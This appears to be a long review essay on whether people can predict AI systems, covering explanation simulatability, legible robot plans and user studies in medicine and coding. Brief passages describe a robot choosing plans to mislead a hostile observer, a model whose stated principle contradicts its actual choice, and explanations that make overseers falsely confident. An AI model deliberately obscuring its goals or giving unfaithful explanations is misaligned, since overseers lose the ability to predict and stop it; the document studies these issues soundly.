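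ChatGPT's users noticed a larger change in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which many of them had been using. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after protests and later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their existing uses to GPT-5 (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that about 13% described some practical dependence on it, such as having built it into their work. Some users told journalists that GPT-5 could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). A Reddit user in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) was in much the same position as the doctor. The user had come to rely on GPT-4o for criticism of fiction, then found that GPT-5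 responded as if it had read a story when it hadn't.

These complaints come from people upset enough to post, so they don't show how common the disruption was or whether anyone's work suffered. Many of the protesters also missed GPT-4o's personality, which is a different loss from a broken expectation. People can adapt when they know they are dealing with something new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who chose to move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had settled into consistent ways of phrasing requests with the old model, but after the switch their phrasing varied about as much as a typical beginner's. A Mistral user who saw only a renamed option had less reason to start trying new phrasings again.

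### From one answer to the next

People also have to form expectations about how a model will answer questions unlike any they have asked before. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people do this the "human generalization function". Given one question and a model's answer to it, the function gives the probability a person then assigns to the model answering another question correctly. Someone who sees a model answer a college physics question will probably expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but will learn nothing about how well it knows Japanese literature.

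A more capable model can produce worse results in use because people choose which questions to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. After trying both, a user might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. With ten questions of each type and the scoring used above, the user scores 10 with the first model and 20 − 100 = −80 with the second.

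To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected about 19,000 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections that range from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers looked for pairs that would.

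They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of two questions whether a person's estimate would change. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT ranked the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly predictable ways, though often mistakenly. Wrong answers also affected people's estimates more than right ones. For random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a changed estimate averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

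Finally, Vafa and colleagues compared the predicted expectations with the actual performance of eight models. If a model's answer is right, the score is b, the probability a person would have given that it would be right. If the answer is wrong, the score is α(1 − b), where α sets how much wrong answers matter. A person facing these stakes should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so an α of 10 corresponds to the 91% threshold in the earlier example. They scaled the average score to between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

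| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when right and wrong answers mattered equally and lowest when the stakes were highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a few good answers from a larger model can lead people to expect too much of the rest. One of the models, Llama-2, could calculate an economic quantity correctly and then fail at basic arithmetic.

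The reversal is real but small. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013 in a test on 500 pairs of questions, and the beliefs came from BERT's predictions of how people would react to a single answer. At 90%, the threshold closest to the ten-to-one example, GPT-4 was still the best. The highest-stakes score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. Judging by the figures, people would have given each model, on average, roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. Someone who needed 99% certainty would seldom have used either. The result is better evidence that people's doubts did not improve as models did than that GPT-4 was the more dangerous choice.

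All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models would get far more of these questions right, but that alone would not make them easier to use when mistakes have serious consequences, because the remaining errors could still occur on questions where nobody expects them.

People's expectations go wrong partly because they assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) tested this with mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people find them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, even after seeing many results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence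 to the contrary. The systems in these experiments are old, but the same assumptions could mislead people about any system whose pattern of strengths differs from a person's.

It is less clear that people avoid a system because its errors seem strange. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

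Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have valued a turn at 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Participants bid less than the tool's record justified and reacted only weakly to differences in it, though they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care about how clearly they can see where a tool fails, and that both patterns were about equally clear here. For example, people don't mind that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, because they know what to expect from it. The experiment didn't vary how easy the pattern was to learn, so this explanation still needs a test.

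### Predictable to whom?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers from Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, argues that AI developers should make predictability a goal in its own right and give it priority over performance. The aim is to predict whether a result will be good (correct or safe, for example), which is often possible without predicting the result itself. A company may want a marketing speech to be surprising and still want to know beforehand that it will contain nothing offensive.

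The paper defines predictability relative to whoever or whatever is doing the predicting. In simplified form, the unpredictability of a system is

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

where v is how well the system actually does, p̂ is a forecast of this, and S is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets worse. The minimum is taken over all the predictors available within some budget of data, time and computing power. Q is therefore the average penalty that even the best of these predictors would incur.

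The paper illustrates this with six self-driving cars, each of which succeeds 62.5% of the time. One car's success depends on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two others' on both. The last two follow no simple pattern. A passenger who can take account of only one factor can predict the first two cars well, and a passenger who can combine two factors can predict the first four. If a system behaves randomly, some unpredictability will remain however much a passenger can take into account, just as nobody can reliably predict the toss of a biased coin. A car that always crashes is perfectly predictable, so predictability is also not enough by itself.

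On this definition, an expert and a novice are two predictors with different resources, so the same system can be predictable for one and not for the other. The predictor could also be the system's own estimate of its confidence, or a separate program trained on records of past successes and failures. In one experiment that the paper describes, a small program predicted which data-formatting tasks several versions of GPT-3 would fail. Declining the tasks with less than a 1% predicted chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. A similar program could warn a novice about the second model's trouble with dates, and the novice would then earn 75 without understanding the model.

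People also don't always use the information they have. The paper cites tests in which language models made more errors on questions that people considered harder. Human difficulty can therefore be a useful guide to some systems, even though it misled ChatGPT's users on the mathematics problems. Yet the people in the cited tests were poor at spotting the wrong answers.

### Feeling able to predict

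A person may be sure they know what a system will do and be wrong. To study the feeling separately from the ability, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire of six statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Two statements cover each of three aspects:

- Epistemic predictability: whether people feel they have seen enough of the system to know how it behaves.
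- Aleatory predictability: whether they think it behaves consistently and for reasons they can identify.
- Effective predictability: whether they feel able, overall, to tell what it will do.

The first two aspects can differ, since someone can know everything about a die and still be unable to say how it will land. In practice, people who rated one aspect highly nearly always rated the others highly too, with correlations of about 0.9, and Schuff and colleagues consider it reasonable to use a single average.

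Two hundred people who had been working with a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative filled in the questionnaire. The program adds up scores for individual words and handles negation badly, so it labelled both "Average food at best" and "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants studied 20 examples and then predicted how the program would label new sentences. How predictable they felt the program was had a correlation of only 0.05 with how well they predicted it. But an analysis that controlled for trust and several other factors found that people who felt more able to predict the program were moderately better at it, and that those who trusted the program more were worse.

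When the researchers added random noise to the program's word scores, participants predicted its behavior much less accurately, but their ratings did not drop significantly. Each noisy version had only 25 participants, so the study could have missed a small drop. Changing how the program displayed an explanation altered the ratings but did not improve the predictions.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. One of their earlier studies supports this. It used coloured shapes with arbitrary labels, so nobody could have prior opinions about them, and participants' ratings did distinguish more predictable systems from less predictable ones. Chatbots answer in ordinary language about familiar subjects, so they probably resemble the restaurant reviews more than the shapes. Users would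 get a better test of whether they understand a chatbot by writing down some predictions and checking them than by relying on how confident they feel.

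## Do explanations help people predict an AI system?

People can try to predict a chatbot by watching where it succeeds and fails, or by asking it to explain an answer. It will usually give a fluent explanation. To test whether the explanation helps, a researcher can show it to people, ask them what the model will do on a slightly different question, and compare their predictions with the model's actual answer.

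Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a measurement they call counterfactual simulatability. "Counterfactual" here just means a changed version of the original input. The idea is older, but they were the first to apply it to explanations in free-form language. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
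3. An observer who has read the original question, answer and explanation states what the model will answer to each new question, or that they cannot tell.
4. The researchers put the new questions to the model and compare its answers with the predictions.

### Generality and precision

Chen and colleagues write the observer's mental model as a function h. Given a new question x′, h(x′) is either the answer the observer expects or ⊥, which stands for "cannot tell". The questions for which h returns an answer are called simulatable, and two measures are calculated from them:

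- Precision is the share of simulatable questions on which the observer's prediction matches the model's actual answer.
- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions. It is high if the explanation helps with many different questions.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked if it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Suppose an observer then considers four new questions. GPT-4 gave the first answer in the table, and the others are invented.

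| New question | Observer's prediction | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to find bacon in Rabat? | Yes | Yes |
| Do restaurants in Morocco serve ham? | No | No |
| Is it hard to find a swimming pool in Casablanca? | Cannot tell | Not needed |

The observer is right about two of the three simulatable questions, so precision is 2/3. We can measure the similarity of two questions by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words like "is" and "in". The first two questions share "hard" and "find" out of seven distinct words, and the third shares nothing with either. The average similarity is (2/7 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.10, so generality is about 0.90.

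Both measures depend on what the observer already knows. An observer who reads the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" would expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the model doesn't class pigs as omnivores, it may answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, and the observer's prediction will be wrong. Chen and colleagues told their observers to follow the explanation where it applied and fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge, but observers still disagreed about what some explanations implied. After reading that monkeys don't outlive humans because their average lifespan is shorter, some thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" and others did not.

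The main test used yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for random guessing. An explanation's precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how convincing people found it. RLHF rewards explanations that people like, so it may do little to make explanations more informative about the model.

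### Explanations of longer answers

Nobody can predict a whole news summary word for word, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader's mental model return a set of possible outputs instead of a single answer. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony. To estimate precision, the researchers split each explanation into small pieces of information and checked how many of the expected pieces appeared in the new output.

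Human annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The medical explanations were also less general, since they depended on details like how long a patient had been sneezing. The medical figures are less reliable, because the program that split the explanations into pieces was correct only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for news. But when the researchers gave the model its original explanations while it wrote the new outputs, precision was 100%. They conclude that the medical scores were low because the model normally departed from its explanations.

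The high score for news is weak evidence that explanations help, because most people would expect a summary to include the key event without an explanation from the model. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers also need to know how well the observer would have done without it.

### With and without the explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made this comparison with the same kind of yes/no questions. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more right answers in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from practice, since the round with explanations always came second. But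 the overall result fits Schuff and colleagues' finding that people can feel better able to predict a system without being better at it.

Explanations often did not cover what had changed in the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley because Oscars are awards and are the wrong shape and weight. The follow-up question was whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to match the pins' size, shape and weight. A reader could reasonably predict either answer, depending on which part of the explanation they thought mattered more. On questions that changed an assumption like this, participants were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them.

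Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, and explanations seemed to help them far more than they helped people. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about 30 percentage points on average, and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained about 15. However, the models could decline to make a prediction, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. Much of the models' gain came from declining less often.

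A rough correction is to assume that a judge would have answered half of the questions it declined correctly. On one set of follow-up questions, written by GPT-4, the weaker judge predicted 48% of GPT-4's answers correctly without explanations and declined 43% of the time. With explanations, it predicted 81% correctly and declined 9% of the time. The correction raises these scores to about 69% and 85%, which reduces the gain from 33 points to 16. It also reduces the stronger judge's gain from 15 points to 7. People's accuracy on a smaller sample of such questions rose only from 46% to 47%, so the judges still appear to have gained more.

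Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test with newer models but no human observers. They collected 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, covering heart disease, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects. For example, two patients might differ only in age and cholesterol. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged the first case and explained their judgment. Five language models, some of them among the eighteen, then predicted the judgment on the second case.

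Explanations from every model improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Since a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, Mayne and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produced. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, or about 35%. Across the eighteen models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

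These are averages, and some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would let the car continue straight again.

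### What the explanation adds

An explanation could help a reader by revealing how the model reached its answer, or by helping the reader think about the question. To separate these effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and fell less for the other families. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on a model having information about itself.

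A second experiment this year found something similar. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small models answer questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning improved these predictions by 18 to 24 points, while reading a justification written after the answer improved them by only 3 to 4. But Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by about 18 points, compared with 24 for its own, so much of the benefit came from help with the passage.

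A language model acting as the observer may also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of simple text classifiers. Each classifier had got half of the chosen cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have predicted at least 40% of its mistakes. The same cases may have been difficult for them too. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

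The researchers then hid the names of the categories, so the observer had to work out what "Class 1" meant. The best-scoring explanation in that version revealed the category's name and contained nothing about how the classifier worked, so a high simulatability score can come from a hint about the test.

Explanations drawn from a model's internal workings might avoid some of these problems, but so far they have not helped with prediction in ordinary cases. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and found its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They then gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and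 asked if the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the predictor's accuracy. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool stated a causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

### The explanation and its reader

Mayne and colleagues' results show that the same kind of explanation can help some readers more than others. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures. The two strongest predictors were tested on a smaller sample.

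| Predictor | Without explanation | With explanation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The weaker predictors gained more from explanations, even after allowing for their lower starting point. One reason is that they more often expected a model's judgment to change when it didn't, and explanations reduced this error. When the judgment stayed the same in the second case, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% with one. Gemini 3 Flash made this mistake only 17% of the time without an explanation. The benefit of an explanation therefore depends partly on what its reader would otherwise get wrong.

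How useful an explanation is depends only partly on the reader. The five predictors largely agreed on which models were easier to predict from their explanations, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. In Hong and Roth's experiment with passages, replacing GPT-5 mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor reduced the gain from Llama 3's reasoning from 24 points to 18, but reasoning was still the most useful kind of explanation.

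Simulatability is therefore best understood as a property of an explanation and a reader together, though the explanation itself contributes to it. A developer can turn it into a property of the explanation alone by holding the reader fixed, just as holding H fixed turns Aligned(A, H) into a property of A. Chen and colleagues contrast simulatability with faithfulness, which means that an explanation matches how the model reaches its answers. The raw numbers that make up a model are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no person could use them to predict an answer.

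The choice of reader matters because most of these studies used language models to stand in for people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human observers about as well as the observers agreed with each other. But in Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, the language models' yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. A developer who chose explanations because they helped GPT-4.1 could end up with explanations that mostly make people more confident. A falsely confident overseer, like the novice who wrongly believed they could spot 90% of harmful tasks, might let one run.

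### Actions that reveal a goal

The way a robot moves can also help people predict what it will do. Researchers call a plan legible if its actions reveal the goal to someone who doesn't know it, and predictable if its actions are what someone who knows the goal would expect. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* gives a method for producing legible plans, building on earlier work by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa on robot arms.

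Suppose a hospital robot is going to either the ward or the pharmacy. The quickest route to either takes 10 minutes and starts along the main corridor. The robot could also reach the ward by a side corridor in 12 minutes, but going that way to the pharmacy would take 20. A nurse who knows the robot is going to the ward will expect it to take the main corridor, so that route is more predictable. A nurse who doesn't know can't tell where it is going from seeing it in the main corridor, but will probably guess the ward if it turns into the side corridor.

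Persiani and Hellström model the observer's guess by scoring how efficient the robot's actions would be for each possible goal:

R = (cost of the best plan for the goal) / (cost of the best plan for the goal that includes the observed actions)

The observer gives each goal a probability proportional to e^(R/τ), so a goal with a higher R is more likely, and a smaller τ means a more decisive observer. In the main corridor, R is 1 for both destinations, so each has a probability of 50%. In the side corridor, R is 10/12 for the ward and 10/20 for the pharmacy. With τ = 0.1 and no prior reason to favour either, the nurse would be about 97% sure that the robot was going to the ward. A plan is more legible the more certain it makes the observer of the true goal. Here the more legible route takes two minutes longer, and Persiani and Hellström found in their tests that more legible plans are usually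 somewhat less efficient.

This calculation assumes that the nurse knows where the corridors lead. A new nurse might believe that the side corridor goes only to the laundry, and would draw the wrong conclusion from the same turn. To be legible to her, the robot has to plan with her mistaken map, even though it has a correct one. Persiani and Hellström call this a second-order theory of mind, because the robot needs a model of the nurse's model of the robot. They leave aside cases where the two models differ so much that the robot's plan makes no sense to the observer. In those cases the robot may need to explain itself, and the difficulties with explanations would apply again.

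A legible plan reveals a harmful goal as readily as a good one, which would help an overseer decide when to stop the robot. But the ability to plan legibly can be misused. Persiani and Hellström cite work by Kulkarni and colleagues on methods that can produce revealing or deliberately obscure plans, depending on whether the observer is friendly or hostile. A robot with an accurate model of the new nurse could choose the side corridor to mislead her.

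Principles for managing the risks of AI agents now include legibility, alongside auditability and human oversight. Applying the principle of legibility means deciding who must be able to follow what the agent is doing. A coding agent's record of its actions might be clear to the engineer who maintains it but meaningless to an accountant using it to reconcile a company's books. If the accountant has to notice a problem and stop the agent, the record needs to be legible to the accountant.

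## Do experts and novices get different results from the same model?

If the relational accounts are right about how much understanding matters, an engineer and an accountant who interpret the same agent's record differently should also get different results from the agent. To test this, researchers can keep the model the same and change the person. Medicine is a convenient place to start because researchers can give a chatbot a case on which doctors already agree, then see what happens when a member of the public has to ask about it.

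### A chatbot in the hands of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine falling ill at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

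For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from the doctors' list. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

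The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios directly, and recorded how often a relevant condition came up when participants questioned the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation: mentions a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Alone: chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

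Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

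The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, compared with 95% of the time when they had the full text, and participants then left it out of their answers about half the time. A model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, compared with the roughly 34% expected from picking the model's suggestions at random, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

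To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others narrowed the conversation with questions like "Could this be related to stress?"

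The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, the model focused on a side issue, such as a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. In the most alarming case, two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second wrote that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

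A doctor would have known to include that word, since a sudden onset is one of the main reasons to suspect a bleed. But when Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, one lay participant redirected it and reached the right answer.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues found that the three models' scores on medical exam questions about a condition had little to do with how well people did when using them for that condition. Developers often cite such scores as evidence that a model is ready to give medical advice. The study used 236 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

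*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes such results to a "preformulation gap". The writer of an exam case has already selected the relevant facts and put them in order. A patient with a stomach ache doesn't know which details matter, so a doctor has to draw them out, and this questioning is much of the work of diagnosis. In an older study that the paper cites, doctors who had only read the referral letter and taken the patient's history reached the diagnosis that was finally accepted in 66 of 80 cases.

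Simulated patients were a poor guide to how real users did, even though they had to hold a conversation. The researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, under instructions to behave as if it had no medical knowledge and to use plain language. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much better than real users. Their results were also far more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at choosing the level of care was only weakly related to real users' success on the same scenario, and their success at naming conditions was not related at all.

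A language model playing a layperson probably still reports its symptoms in full and reads the whole reply. It can imitate a patient's vocabulary more easily than a patient's uncertainty about what to mention.

### Would newer models do better?

The trial ran between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones. Nobody seems to have repeated it with human users and current models. According to the gastroenterology blog gutsandgrowth (2026), OpenAI responded that its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. If so, less information may now be lost at the start of a conversation.

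Tests without human users suggest that models have become better at asking for information but were still uneven at it this year. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request clinical details one at a time. Overall accuracy ranged from 40.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models generally scored higher. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gave 60 difficult cases to AI models and to resident physicians, who could ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models about 27%, partly because the models tended to stop asking questions too soon.

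Some medical training might help a user choose between a model's suggestions, which asking better questions would not directly do. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model reached the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Members of the public in the Oxford trial gained nothing from using a language model. But the two trials used different cases, which may explain the contrast as much as the students' training does.

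### Physicians and citations

Physicians should be better able than most people to reject a bad medical answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. After answering each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a system that runs on the language model Llama 4 Scout and cites passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

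After 46 physicians reconsidered their answers with CORA's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Of these physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice, since the study had no group that reconsidered without CORA's help.

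The published counts also make it possible to work out how the physicians would have done by following other rules.

| Rule | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the physician's first answer | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the physicians actually did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always accept CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| Choose the right answer whenever either had it | 692 | 94.0% |

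Someone with no medical training who accepted every answer CORA gave would have scored 87.5% on these questions, more than the physicians scored. The physicians' knowledge could have added another 6.5 points, but only if they had known when to overrule CORA. The novice's advantage would disappear outside this kind of test, because the physicians were given questions that were already written. The trial with the public shows how much can go wrong when people have to write their own.

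The physicians had particular trouble when CORA was wrong but its citations seemed to support its answer. In 48 decisions, a physician's first answer was correct and CORA's was not. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only two of the 25 where none did. Relying on citations was usually sensible, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't.

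These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the answer may have persuaded some of them first and led them to read the passages generously.

It is unknown whether experience protected anyone from false reliance. Average accuracy improved at every level of experience, and 20 of the 46 physicians had practised for at least ten years after their training. But the researchers break down only the accuracy gains by experience, and the 17 abandoned answers would be too few to break down the same way. General training about AI may not be enough to prevent false reliance. A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, which the researchers cite, found that flawed suggestions from a language model reduced the accuracy of physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

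### Experts and novices on the same task

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company the same half-hour task and the same coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This avoids the problem of comparing lay people in one trial with physicians in another, where the tasks differ too much. They counted eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on a questionnaire about their experience and confidence in data science.

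The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions noted that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to find a substitute. Without human guidance, the agent built a circular model. It might, for instance, label employees as likely to leave if they worked long hours and attended few meetings, then predict this label from their hours and meetings. Such a model can score above 90% accuracy without having learned anything about who leaves. Of the 15 submissions that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

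Two experts noticed that their models were circular, but no novice did. When the researchers asked participants what they had built, experts averaged 51% for understanding and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to three subordinate agents, chosen not to look at their intermediate reasoning, and run out of time before reviewing the result. Three experts and five novices could not say whether the data recorded who had left.

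Experts and novices differed less in the validity of their work than in how well they understood it. Experts' submissions scored 59% for validity and novices' 50%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Novices finished more of the task. Participants who understood their work well completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the rest, which suggests that checking the agent took much of the half hour.

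Other comparisons in programming point in the same direction, but not uniformly. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), more experienced programmers got more tasks right and seemed to benefit more from agents. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier studies in which experience helped people use AI, made no significant difference, or was associated with worse performance. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that skilled programmers understood code better than unskilled ones, even when an agent had written it. They were also better at extending the code without help after using a chatbot, but not after using an agent. Experts who delegate everything may lose some of the advantage that would have made them good overseers.

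### Knowing the subject and knowing the system

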